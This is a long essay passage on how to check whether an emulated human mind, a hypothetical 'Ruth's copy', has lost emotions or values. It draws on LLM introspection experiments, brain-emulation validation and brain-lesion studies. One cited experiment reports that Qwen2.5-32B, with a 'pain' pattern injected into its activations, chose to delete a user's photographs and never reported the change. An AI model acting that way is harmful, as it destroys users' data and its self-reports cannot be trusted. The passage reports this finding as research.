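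Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are specifically detecting changes to their internal states. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used ordinary text to tell the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported these trials as injections too, and still failed to distinguish the two when given a separate answer for manipulated text. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual. Detecting that would still be useful to a reflector if only losses made its situation unusual, but idealization does too. A copy of Ruth that wakes up without a body, knowing many things she never learned, has good reason to feel odd even if the designers have made no mistakes.

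A model's training also affects how readily it reports a change. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that later training gives models a default "no", which evidence of an injection has to overcome. Before this training, the model Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. After it, the model detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. Disabling the part of its internal activity that drives refusals raised detection to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms, so much of the trained model's failure to report injections came from a tendency to deny them. The order of the questions can also matter. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process images, correct reports fell from 34.7% to zero when the researchers asked about injected concepts before asking what was in the picture.

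An injected word such as "bread" has no moral importance. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) instead injected a pattern that other researchers had linked to pain into Qwen2.5-32B, then had the model choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when he injected a pattern for sadness. Yet when he asked the model what had changed, it named pain in none of 2,880 trials. A simple classifier that read the activations could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy, and after special training, two smaller models reported the state without error. An observer could have detected the change in Qwen2.5-32B from its choices or activations, but not from its answers about what had changed.

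Izawa and colleagues tested a lasting impairment, which is closer to what might go wrong with an emulation. They stored models' parameters at lower precision, a common way to save memory that can degrade performance. Four models, each tested at two levels of reduced precision, could not reliably report their condition, even when shown their own writing. The change was again detectable in their activations, with almost perfect accuracy in the early layers. At the milder level, the models may have lost too little to have much to report. At the harsher level, a trained judge could identify the degraded text more than 85% of the time when it saw texts from all three versions side by side. When it judged one text alone, its accuracy was only about 38%, compared with 33% for guessing. The judge was an undamaged model, so its accuracy fell only because it had no other texts for comparison.

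The last column of the table repeats the earlier calculation with these measured rates in place of the invented ones. It starts from the same 30% suspicion and shows how much suspicion remains after the model reports no change. The calculation treats an observed false-alarm rate of zero as exactly zero.

| Model and change | Reports a real change | False alarms | Suspicion after "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
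| Claude Opus 4.1, injected concept (Lindsey) | about 20% | 0 in 100 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, injected concept (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 0 in 50 | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B, injected concept (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 0 in 30 | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B, injected concept (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 0% | 28% |
| The same model with refusals disabled | 63.8% | 7.3% | 14% |
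| Qwen2.5-32B, injected pain (Ferrara) | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Lindsey also required the model to name the concept. In most of them, the models had an easier task than a damaged reflector would, because the researchers had told them that someone might interfere with them and had searched for the settings at which they did best. The researchers also injected concepts, and an omission may be harder to detect than an addition. On the other hand, newer models may do better, since Opus 4.1 dates from 2025 and Lindsey found that the most capable models he tested did best. An emulation would also inherit its original's self-knowledge, which may be better than any language model's.

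### Approving a successor with the same flaw

Inside checks would do the most harm where reflectors help design their own successors. Reflectors without hunger might see no need to restore it. Similarly, Ruth's copy would probably consider a successor with Ruth's lasting anger obsessive, and would pick a calmer one for reasons it could explain and defend.

More rounds of improvement don't necessarily help. Suppose the copy has a patchy memory, which each generation has an even chance of noticing and repairing, and a weakened concern for strangers, which no generation notices. After five generations, the memory fault has a 1 in 32 chance of remaining, while the weakened concern is certain to remain. The reflectors are now better at most things, and their assurances are probably more persuasive, but the faults left after repeated repair are the ones they are worst at noticing.

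Such a line of reflectors could settle into one of the stable endpoints that Yudkowsky, with satisfactory designs in mind, called "self-consistent attractors".

He came closer to the problem when he discussed infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. He wrote that if an AI extrapolated such a person's wishes in isolation, it might find that the person lacked the moral and social complexity to want what most other people would call rescue. He suggested that humanity might define a range of satisfactory starting minds and require any mind outside it to grow into that range before deciding how to develop further. He did not claim to have settled the matter and allowed that a later civilization might ask what was wrong with letting such minds develop in their own way.

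Under a requirement like this, someone other than Ruth's copy would decide whether the copy is fit to reflect. Her specification already does this on a small scale, provided that no copy may edit it. Yudkowsky also proposed, as a general safety rule, trusting nothing until you see that it works better than you do. Ruth's copy may soon be better than she is at philosophy. But if it cannot tell whether its compassion has faded, she should not trust it to check its own compassion or approve a successor's.

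## Checking an emulated brain from its parts upward

The designers can learn a good deal about Ruth's copy without asking it anything. A simulated neuron is a small piece of software, so a tester can give it the same input as a living neuron and compare the outputs. If they match, the tester connects a few thousand simulated neurons and compares that circuit with living tissue. The tester moves on to behaviour only once the circuits match too.

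Yudkowsky wanted a test that didn't involve running whole brains, because trial runs might create and end people. An AI would test single neurons, the synapses between them, and pieces of brain no larger than about two cortical columns. (A cortical column is a narrow cylinder of the brain's outer layer containing thousands of neurons.) If pieces of that size were faithful, the AI could infer that a whole brain built from them would be too.

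He hoped this would also mean that the AI wouldn't need to understand what the whole brain does, or which of its details people would refuse to lose. An AI that knew nothing about compassion might still preserve it by emulating the cells accurately.

Errors too small to matter in one part can all be biased in the same direction, a weakness of this method that Yudkowsky himself saw. Heat constantly jostles a neuron, so a tester might ignore any error as small as one phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a material, and miss the combined effect of many such errors.

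### How small errors add up

Suppose that each simulated synapse releases 0.1% too much serotonin on average, and that individual synapses scatter around this average by 10%. Call the bias b = 0.001 and the random spread s = 0.1, and measure both in units of one synapse's normal release. Over N synapses, the errors add up to

total bias = b × N

typical random error = s × √N

| Synapses | Total bias | Typical random error |
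|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

In a single synapse, the bias is a hundredth of the random spread. A tester who accepted any synapse within 20% of its living counterpart would pass about 95% of them, with or without the bias. Repeated measurements of one synapse would eventually reveal it. If they also scatter by 10%, and the tester wants a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real bias, the number of measurements needed is

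n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / b)² ≈ 78,000

The tester could measure 78,000 synapses once each, since measuring one synapse 78,000 times is impractical. Another option is to compare the total release of a million simulated synapses with that of their living counterparts, where the bias is ten times the random error. Two cortical columns contain more than enough synapses for this. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report about 523 million synapses in one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

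The tester has to add up the right quantity. If the bias is in serotonin and the tester counts nerve impulses, the totals may agree despite the bias. The test also needs measurements of serotonin release in living tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals that brains use. Much of the biological data needed for such tests therefore doesn't exist, even though the statistics are easy.

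The √N in the formula assumes that the random errors are independent, meaning that you can't predict one synapse's error from another's. If the errors of any two synapses had a correlation of just 0.001, the typical random error over a million synapses would be about 3,200 instead of 100, and would exceed the bias. Measurement errors can also share a cause. A sensor that reads 0.1% too high on living tissue would hide the bias completely, and taking more measurements with it would not help.

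The designers still can't tell from this whether the bias matters. It is 0.1% of the total release however many synapses they count, while the random error falls from 10% for one synapse to 0.01% for a million. An error far smaller than the noise in each part can therefore be much larger than the noise in the whole, so a simulation can meet Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard at every synapse but fail it for the whole brain. But Ruth's own serotonin probably varies by more than 0.1% over a morning, and feedback in her brain might cancel or amplify the bias. Testing two columns can show that the bias exists, but not how it affects her opinion of landlords.

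### Choosing the level of detail

There is no natural scale at which to model a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from a single equation for a whole population of neurons down to individual molecules. More detail should make an emulation more faithful, but it needs more data and computing power.

Linssen and Koene argue that designers should use functional tests to make this trade-off, since theory does not tell them which details matter. One of their examples is the time step, the small interval by which a computer advances a simulation. Halving it roughly doubles the work. If the steps are too long, neurons fire together when they shouldn't, and this false synchrony fades as the steps get shorter. The designers can keep shortening them until the results stop changing. This test doesn't require any data from Ruth, but it shows only that the computer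 is solving the model's equations accurately, and the equations may still be wrong.

Other choices are harder. Detailed models divide each neuron into thousands of compartments. Merging compartments saves computing power, but the error grows gradually and there is no established rule for when to stop. Designers can store each number with 64 bits of precision, eight, or even one. The software that traces neurons through a scan can miss synapses, and running it longer finds more of them, but with diminishing returns. Because synapses probably hold memories, Linssen and Koene expect such gaps to look like amnesia. Ruth's specification requires the copy to keep the memories behind her moral views, so cost can't be the only consideration in deciding how long to run the software.

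The tests come in two groups. The first measures how often neurons in a network fire, how the gaps between impulses vary, how closely neurons fire together, and how they respond to a stimulus. The second includes tests of the person's ability to sort cards when the rule changes without warning, plan several moves ahead, hold a sequence in memory, understand other people, and recall particular private events. The tests in this second group need a running mind, so a designer who accepts Yudkowsky's worry must either do without them or treat the test subject as a person who might be harmed. Testing the parts first at least reduces the number of such runs.

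Even a mismatch can be hard to interpret. Researchers generally cannot read the meaning of neural activity, so they may not know how a difference in firing affects a thought. Many of the tests also have no agreed pass mark. Testers who vary one setting at a time can miss combined effects. Linssen and Koene compare this to the genetics of intelligence, where studies have linked test scores to hundreds of genetic variants, each of which accounts for a tiny part of the differences between people.

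Another difficulty for Ruth's designers is that most standard tests measure ability. If her copy had lost its concern for strangers, it might still sort cards as well as she does. Tests of social understanding come closer to measuring that concern, but a person can understand very well what someone else is feeling and not care.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives a rough idea of how far a set of tests can take the designers. It divides success into levels, paraphrased here:

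| Level | What the project has achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | An inventory of the brain's parts, and a complete scan |
| 2 | A database that maps the parts found in the scan |
| 3 | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as sleep and waking |
| 4 | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Activity characteristic of one particular brain |
| 6 | A person who can fill a human social role, has the original's kind of experiences, or is a continuation of the original (three separate criteria) |

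A reflector must reach at least level 5. Designers can test for levels 3 and 4 with data from many different people, but testing for level 5 requires data from Ruth, which could be hard to get. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, current methods of mapping every synapse start with a dead brain and cut it into extremely thin slices. To compare the copy with Ruth's neurons, someone would have to record them while she was alive, but recordings from living people are made during medical treatment and cover only tiny areas. Her specification assumes that she will still be alive after the scan to be compared with her copy, which would require a scanning method that nobody has.

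### What a model of neurons leaves out

Most brain models consist of neurons and the connections between them. Even in a worm with about 300 neurons, the connections don't fully determine how signals travel. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because some travelled outside the synapses. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no worm simulation that included them.

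Some of the best evidence that body chemistry affects people's moods comes from medicine. Too little thyroid hormone can cause low mood and slow thinking. High doses of steroid drugs, which imitate the stress hormone cortisol, can make patients manic or depressed. Interferon, a protein that the immune system uses as a signal, made many hepatitis patients depressed when doctors treated them with it. In the steroid and interferon cases, treatment changed the chemistry and the mood followed, so it is hard to argue that the chemistry was only a by-product of the mood.

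The evidence on dopamine is less direct. Linssen and Koene cite a common variant in the gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. People with the favourable version tend to have better working memory, but this is a correlation and concerns memory rather than mood. The evidence on blood supply is that depression and apathy are common after a stroke. But a stroke also kills neurons, so this is weak evidence about an emulation that never runs short of oxygen. The evidence is weakest for glia, the cells that support neurons and regulate the chemicals around them. In rats, destroying one type of glial cell at the front of the brain produced behaviour that resembled depression.

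If the model left out hormones, Ruth's copy could still be healthy, but it would stay in one bodily state, set by how the modellers chose to make the simulated neurons respond. That state might be Ruth's at eleven in the morning, when she is fed, rested and unafraid. Each simulated neuron could pass its tests, since testers would have measured the living neurons in the same state. But Ruth also thinks about evictions when she is frightened or exhausted, and her views come from all of these states. The copy would have lost the influence of the other states, and tests done in only one state could not reveal the loss.

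### Worms, flies and mice

The largest piece of human brain scanned in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and human proofreaders have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The Allen Institute, a research centre that contributed to the 2025 survey, thinks a human emulation is likely a few decades away. Evidence on how well validation from the parts upward works therefore has to come from animals.

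The worm *C. elegans* is the smallest of these. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its body sent no information back to its nervous system. BAAIWorm, which followed in 2024, added that feedback, and its worm zigzags realistically towards food. It has 136 neurons, less than half of the real worm's total. Its makers compared five of them with recordings from living cells and set the rest by analogy. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than if the model had predicted those recordings.

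The fruit fly provides a better test. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled more than 127,000 neurons using a complete wiring map of a fly's brain. They fitted a single number, the strength of a synapse, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would drive one feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then simulated feeding and grooming, and compared the predictions with experiments in which researchers had recorded, silenced or activated neurons in living flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases.

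This is an impressive result for a model with one adjustable number. It suggests that for some behaviours the wiring matters far more than the details of the cells. But feeding and grooming are short, fairly fixed responses that biologists already understood well, and the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them. The result therefore gives little reason to assume that the same simplifications would work for simulating a person who changes their mind about justice. Shiu is also an author of the 2025 survey, whose web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, discloses that he owns shares in Eon Systems, a company that builds on his model.

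The best-validated work in mice covers small parts of the cortex. Billeh and colleagues (2020) modelled a column of the visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and a surrounding ring of simpler ones. They tuned the connections to match recordings from living mice, then checked how the neurons responded to moving stripes. The firing rates and direction preferences were realistic, and other laboratories later confirmed some of the model's predictions. Three years later, Rimehaug and colleagues compared the model with a different measurement, the pattern of electric current flowing in and out of cells at each depth of the cortex. The model did not match this pattern, so they improved the match by changing the strengths of connections and adding feedback from elsewhere in the brain.

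So the model had passed its original tests with the wrong connection strengths and without an important source of input. The problem is general, because different settings of neurons and synapses can produce much the same activity, as critics of the Blue Brain Project pointed out about its simulation of 4.2 million rat neurons. Two emulations of Ruth might agree on everything measured so far and still answer the first new question differently. Testers can reduce this risk by holding back some types of measurement until the model is finished, as Rimehaug's team did in effect. They should also disturb the brain and the model in the same way, for instance by silencing the same neurons in both, since models that agree at rest may respond differently.

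### The fly that nobody had uploaded

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked to some food, stopped to clean itself, and ate. The company's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Kenneth Hayworth, one of Eon's own advisers, replied that he had told the company not to say so without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

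Eon Systems' later explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more modest. The system connects Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model computes a response, and a handful of its output neurons steer the body. A real fly has more than a thousand of these output neurons. The brain and body models exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Eon chose by hand how strongly each output neuron it used would affect the body, and separate software, trained to imitate real flies, controlled the walking. The company calls the visual activity in the demonstration "decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did. It also says that hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

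In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Linssen and Koene's Carboncopies Foundation objected that a body that can already walk can hide almost any fault in the brain model, since it turns even a badly timed signal into a normal step. The foundation argues that even a random number generator could produce something that looked like fly behaviour with this body, and that a proper validation would compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly. Preserving Hope's blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gives a concrete example. A fly's brain has a ring of neurons that works like a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns, and critics asked whether Eon's model had one.

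In the preprint *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues made a similar point by experiment. They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked despite having a worm's brain, so walking was apparently not evidence that the brain was right.

The preprint's reviewers liked the demonstration, but one pointed out that the team could easily have tested its suggestion that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have contributed to the fly's gait. The experiment also differs from Eon's, which used hand-picked links where the sphinx used a trained translator. The third reviewer asked how the team could have recognized a meaningless model if they had not built it to be meaningless.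 One way is to swap in a scrambled brain, because if the behaviour stays the same, it is not evidence about the brain.

Ruth's copy would have the same weakness if it spoke through software trained on her letters and emails. The software might turn whatever the emulated brain did into something Ruth would plausibly say, in which case testers who talked to the copy would mostly be testing the software. They could check for this by scrambling the emulated brain, but a scrambled copy of Ruth might be a person in a dreadful state. They could more safely feed the software random signals and see whether it still sounds like her.

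## Testing for missing emotion

If the testers feed random signals to the software that speaks for Ruth's copy and get nonsense back, they can be fairly confident that the copy's words come from the emulated brain. But the copy may still have lost much of what Ruth feels, because people can lose a good deal of their emotion and still talk sensibly. The best-studied examples are people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews decades of research on these patients. Many have blunted emotions, make terrible decisions and show little insight, yet score normally on intelligence tests.

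Patients with brain damage are an imperfect model of an emulation with a missing emotion. Many become more irritable, and while some studies find that they feel much less than other people, other studies find that their feelings are normal. Schneider and Koenigs suggest that the results for regret may depend on whether the damage reaches a neighbouring area. The patients therefore show altered cognition as well as missing emotion, and a fault in an emulation might have cleaner or messier effects than any injury.

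### A patient who knew the right answers

A man known as EVR was 35 when surgeons removed a brain tumour, leaving this region damaged on both sides. Before the operation he was happily married with two children and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*. Afterwards he lost work because he was unreliable, and went bankrupt in an ill-judged business venture. His marriage ended, a new relationship soon failed, and he moved in with his parents. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that he could take hours to decide where to eat, going through each restaurant's seating plan and menu.

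Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who described the case in 1985, found that he matched or outperformed other people on almost every standard test of intelligence, language and attention. His scores were so good that some people had thought he was malingering.

In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how social life works. They asked him to think of ways out of awkward situations, predict the consequences of actions, plan the steps towards a social goal, and pick the most likely next scene in a cartoon. They also gave him a standard moral interview, with dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. He did at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later recalled that EVR once listed many possible actions and then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

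An examiner who relied on a written moral interview would have judged EVR fit to reflect on ethics. Ruth's copy could pass too. It would remember her years of legal argument, so it could explain why a family should not lose its home in January even if the thought no longer bothered it. If asked whether it should stay on the case, it would say yes, but it might then drop the case.

But EVR was a single, unusually intelligent patient, and others seem to know less than he did. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with damage in this region, nine with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy people. Only the first group was worse than the healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. In another study that Schneider and Koenigs describe, patients thought of fewer workable ways to handle problems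 such as an angry friend at a party. A good interview would therefore detect some damaged reflectors. It would be least likely to detect articulate, well-informed ones, the kind of people designers would probably choose to copy.

EVR had also learned his morals before his injury. People who suffer similar damage in early childhood do worse. When researchers gave them moral dilemmas, they endorsed violence that was more brazenly self-serving than any endorsed by patients injured as adults. Schneider and Koenigs conclude that people need this region to acquire moral judgement. Ruth's copy would start like EVR, with a lifetime of moral learning. But its job is to form views on questions Ruth has never considered, and for those the childhood cases may be the better guide. The copy could therefore do well on every question her testers know how to mark and still do badly on the new ones.

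### Skin conductance

Emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. In 1990, Damasio and colleagues showed emotionally charged pictures to patients with ventromedial damage and recorded weaker skin responses than in healthy people or people with other brain damage. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) used the same method, with pictures of disasters, mutilations and nudes. All six patients with ventromedial damage had impaired responses, while the ten comparison patients who took the test, all with damage elsewhere in the brain, had normal ones.

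The designers' 30% suspicion that Ruth's copy has lost something important fell only to about 29% when the copy assured them that it was fine. A normal skin response would be worth much more. The samples are too small to treat six out of six as a certainty, so a cautious tester can add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group. The test then catches 7/8 of the losses and gives a false alarm for 1/12 of the intact people, and

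P(loss | normal response) = (0.30 × 1/8) / (0.30 × 1/8 + 0.70 × 11/12) ≈ 0.06

This is too optimistic, because all six patients had striking emotional defects that their families and doctors had noticed. A copy with a milder or different loss might respond normally to a picture of a mutilated body. The copy may also have no skin, in which case the testers would have to read the signals its brain sends towards the sweat glands and compare them with recordings from Ruth.

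### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's group designed a card game in the 1990s to reproduce the kind of decision that patients like EVR get wrong. Players receive $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Each card from decks A and B pays $100, and each card from decks C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, and the penalties are much larger in A and B. Over ten cards, the totals are

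A or B: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250

C or D: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

Players don't know these figures or when the game will end.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues revisit an experiment they published in 1997, with ten healthy people and six patients. The healthy players began to sweat before drawing from the bad decks (A and B) and to avoid them, apparently before they could say which decks were bad. The patients sweated after wins and losses but not in anticipation, and they kept drawing from the bad decks. Several of them did so even after working out which decks were bad.

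According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, people learn to associate an option with the bodily feelings that followed it in the past, and those feelings later steer them away from it or toward it. If so, the patients would know that an option was bad but lack the feeling that normally warns people against it.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, argued that the healthy players knew more than they had said. The original experimenters had asked broad questions such as what was going on in the game. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck and estimate its payoffs. When first questioned, after 20 cards, most could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. Throughout the game, the students reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it, so conscious knowledge was enough to explain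 their good choices.

Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis is about the emotional signal, regardless of what else the player knows, and that someone still has to explain why some patients knew which decks were better and still chose badly. Maia and McClelland had tested no patients, but they did offer an explanation (Maia and McClelland, 2005). The bad decks look better early in the game, so a player has to unlearn a first impression, and patients with this damage often find that hard. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah had shuffled the cards to remove the early advantage, and their patients then played about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues think that unlearning itself needs an emotional "stop" signal. Maia and McClelland answer that the damaged region connects directly to areas that select actions, so the signal need not pass through the body.

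Nobody has settled what causes the failure, but the link with the damage holds up. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 people in which poor play was most strongly associated with ventromedial damage. Because the cause is unsettled, Ruth's testers should use both versions of the game. If her copy fails only the original, it may be unable to revise a first impression, which would be a serious fault in a reflector even if its emotions were perfect. If it fails both, the fault may lie elsewhere, perhaps in its working memory, since damage to other frontal areas can also impair a person's play.

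### Moral dilemmas

Koenigs and colleagues presented 50 hypothetical situations to their six patients, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. Eighteen of the situations had no moral content. Eleven were moral but "impersonal", such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal", such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal situations. On the personal ones, the patients were more likely than the other two groups to approve of the harmful act.

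The whole difference came from the 13 personal dilemmas on which people within the comparison groups disagreed, such as whether to smother one's baby to save other people. In these, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. In the remaining eight, such as whether to abandon a baby because it is a burden, every patient said no. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still know the rules against harming people and in favour of saving them, and that these rules are enough to settle the easy cases. When the rules conflict, they suggest, most people's horror at the act strongly influences their answer, while the patients lack that horror and choose the option that saves more people.

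Testers should therefore question Ruth's copy about cases on which Ruth herself wavers. Suppose she would say yes to 40% of them. Her odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 3.1, which is a 76% chance of saying yes. If the testers use 13 such dilemmas and raise the alarm at nine or more yeses, they will wrongly suspect a faithful copy about 3% of the time and catch one as badly affected as the patients about 81% of the time. If the loss merely doubled her odds, they would catch it only 28% of the time. (These figures treat her answers as independent of one another.)

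Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel questioned in 2008 whether the patients' answers showed a utilitarian bias. A utilitarian wants the most good for everyone, counted equally. Someone can approve of the push without that concern, because pushing a stranger to his death doesn't trouble them much. Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Cold or calculating?*, scanned people's brains during such judgements and linked the counterintuitive "utilitarian" answers to a reduced aversion to harming. In 2015, Kahane and others reported that people who readily endorsed such sacrifices were not especially generous or impartial in other ways. Paul Conway, Joshua Greene and colleagues replied in 2018 that the answers mix weak aversion to harm with concern for the greater good. Measuring the two separately, they found that some people do approve of the sacrifice partly out of concern for the greater good.

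Kahane's doubt seems right, at least for the patients. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A utilitarian would normally accept a low offer, since refusing it makes both players poorer, but the patients refuse low offers more often than other people do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the game involves real money while the deaths in a dilemma are imaginary, so the two kinds of test may not measure the same thing. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the contrast between the patients' results on the two tests to two different emotional faults, a lack of concern for others and poor control of frustration, and someone with both is unlikely to be a good example of a utilitarian.

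Ruth's designers could therefore mistake missing emotion for better philosophy if her copy favours saving the greater number more often than she does. A shift the other way also deserves suspicion. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, approved of sacrificing someone to save a greater number less often than healthy people did, and were more emotionally aroused.

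### Whether a missing emotion is a loss

Caltech's press release *Certain Types of Brain Damage Can Improve Utilitarian Moral Judgments, Research Shows* presented the condition of the patients in the 2007 study as a kind of advantage. Some philosophers would partly agree. Peter Singer argued in 2005 that our ancestors could only kill one another at close quarters, so we evolved a strong reaction to pushing someone and none to pulling a switch. He thinks it doesn't matter morally how long ago a method of killing became possible, so we should discount the reaction. Greene, who devised many of the dilemmas, compares such reactions to the automatic settings on a camera, which work well in familiar conditions and badly in strange ones. If Singer and Greene are right, a copy of Ruth that felt no horror at the push would have lost a bias.

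Emotion can make people choose badly. In an experiment by Baba Shiv and colleagues (2005), players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 half the time. The bet was worth $1.25 on average, so they should have taken it every time. Patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain bet more often than healthy people, who became cautious after losing, and the patients ended up with more money.

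Sentimentalists, in a tradition going back to David Hume, hold that moral judgement depends on feelings such as sympathy and approval. Martha Nussbaum goes further in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), arguing that emotions are themselves judgements of value. Grief at a mother's death includes recognising that someone of great importance to one's life has gone. On this view, someone who can state every fact about the death but feels nothing has failed to grasp part of what happened. A reflector in that condition would lack some of the evidence it needs.

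The two sides are closer than they look, because Greene doesn't want people to reason without emotion. Adding up lives matters only to someone who cares about lives. The harder disagreement is over how to tell an emotion that distorts judgement from one that reveals something. Selim Berker objected in 2009 that Singer and Greene can dismiss the reaction to pushing someone only if they have already judged that the difference between pushing and flipping a switch doesn't matter. He added that this judgement may rest on intuition too. One could also explain compassion by evolution, but few people would give it up for that reason.

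EVR's life is good evidence that a person needs emotion to run their own affairs, but neither that case nor those of the other patients show that horror at the push is a perception of anything. A player's dread of a bad deck is useful because it comes from losing money on that deck. Nobody has learned from experience how to feel about pushing strangers off bridges or about the rights of digital minds. I therefore expect feelings to be a better guide to evictions, which Ruth has seen many times, than to the less familiar questions her copy will face.

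Designers don't have to decide who is right before they build the copy. Yudkowsky left the choice of compassion over hatred to the extrapolation, and the designers should leave the judgment of Singer's argument to it too. Ruth's copy should hear the argument with all her reactions intact, as Singer's living readers do, and some of them find it convincing. If the designers had already removed her horror, the copy would accept the argument because it had no reaction against it. If the copy comes to regard its horror as a bias, the designers could reduce the horror at the copy's request, as they plan to do with Ruth's outbursts at her sons.

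Yudkowsky's 2004 paper also explains why an omission can stay hidden. He pictures human values as a sum of components, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ + ..., one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. In his example, a designer gives an AI rough versions of the first ten. Their inaccuracy matters, but the greater danger comes from U₁₁ to U₂₄₅, which the AI ignores altogether. It might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky was criticizing people who wanted to give an AI a short list of moral principles, and he noted that human psychology doesn't really use utility functions. But a model of Ruth could have the same problem if it contained only the emotions its makers had thought of.

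Suppose option A scores 10 on the drives the copy has and −20 on one it lacks, while option B scores 8 and 0. Ruth prefers B, by 8 to −10, and the copy prefers A, by 10 to 8. They agree on any question that doesn't involve the missing drive. Similarly, the patients in the 2007 study gave the usual answers to the eight easy dilemmas, because other considerations were enough to produce them. If one drive in 245 were missing and the testers had tests for ten, their chance of having a test for the right one would be about 4%. They therefore need some tests that don't depend on guessing in advance what is missing.

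### A test battery for Ruth's copy

The studies of patients suggest four kinds of test, which fail in different ways.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal judgement: a moral interview, plus dilemmas on which Ruth wavers | Lost knowledge, poor reasoning, and a shift in how she settles conflicts between rules | A copy that knows the right answer but doesn't act on it, as EVR did |
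| Choice under real stakes: dividing money, answering unfair offers, both versions of the card game | A gap between what the copy says and what it chooses | The cause of the gap, and motives that the games don't involve |
| Bodily or internal signals: the brain's output to the sweat glands before and after a choice | A missing or weakened reaction, even if the copy's answers sound right | A reaction that occurs but no longer affects choice |
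| Conduct over time: months of ordinary work and family contact | Losses that nobody thought to test for | Slow or rare failures, and losses that her routine covers up |

The interview is still worth doing. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* cites studies in which people with brain injuries made normal moral choices but justified them poorly, and the other three tests might miss that. But a digital twin that reasoned with less emotion than its original could do well in an interview, so a pass should count only as weak evidence that no emotion is missing.

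Ruth should take every test several times before the scan, so that the testers know how much her results vary from week to week. Studies of patients usually lack this baseline because nobody expected the injury. The copy should then take the tests before it receives any improvements. The gambling task works because people can't keep an exact tally of four decks, and a copy with a better memory could calculate which decks are best and win without feeling anything. The testers should also write new dilemmas, since Ruth may have read about the man on the bridge and formed an opinion.

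The copy could divide a real sum between a tenants' charity and extra computing time for itself, since play money would mean little to it. Or it could give up some of its calls with Ruth's sons to finish an urgent appeal. Its choices would then involve a real loss, as Ruth's do.

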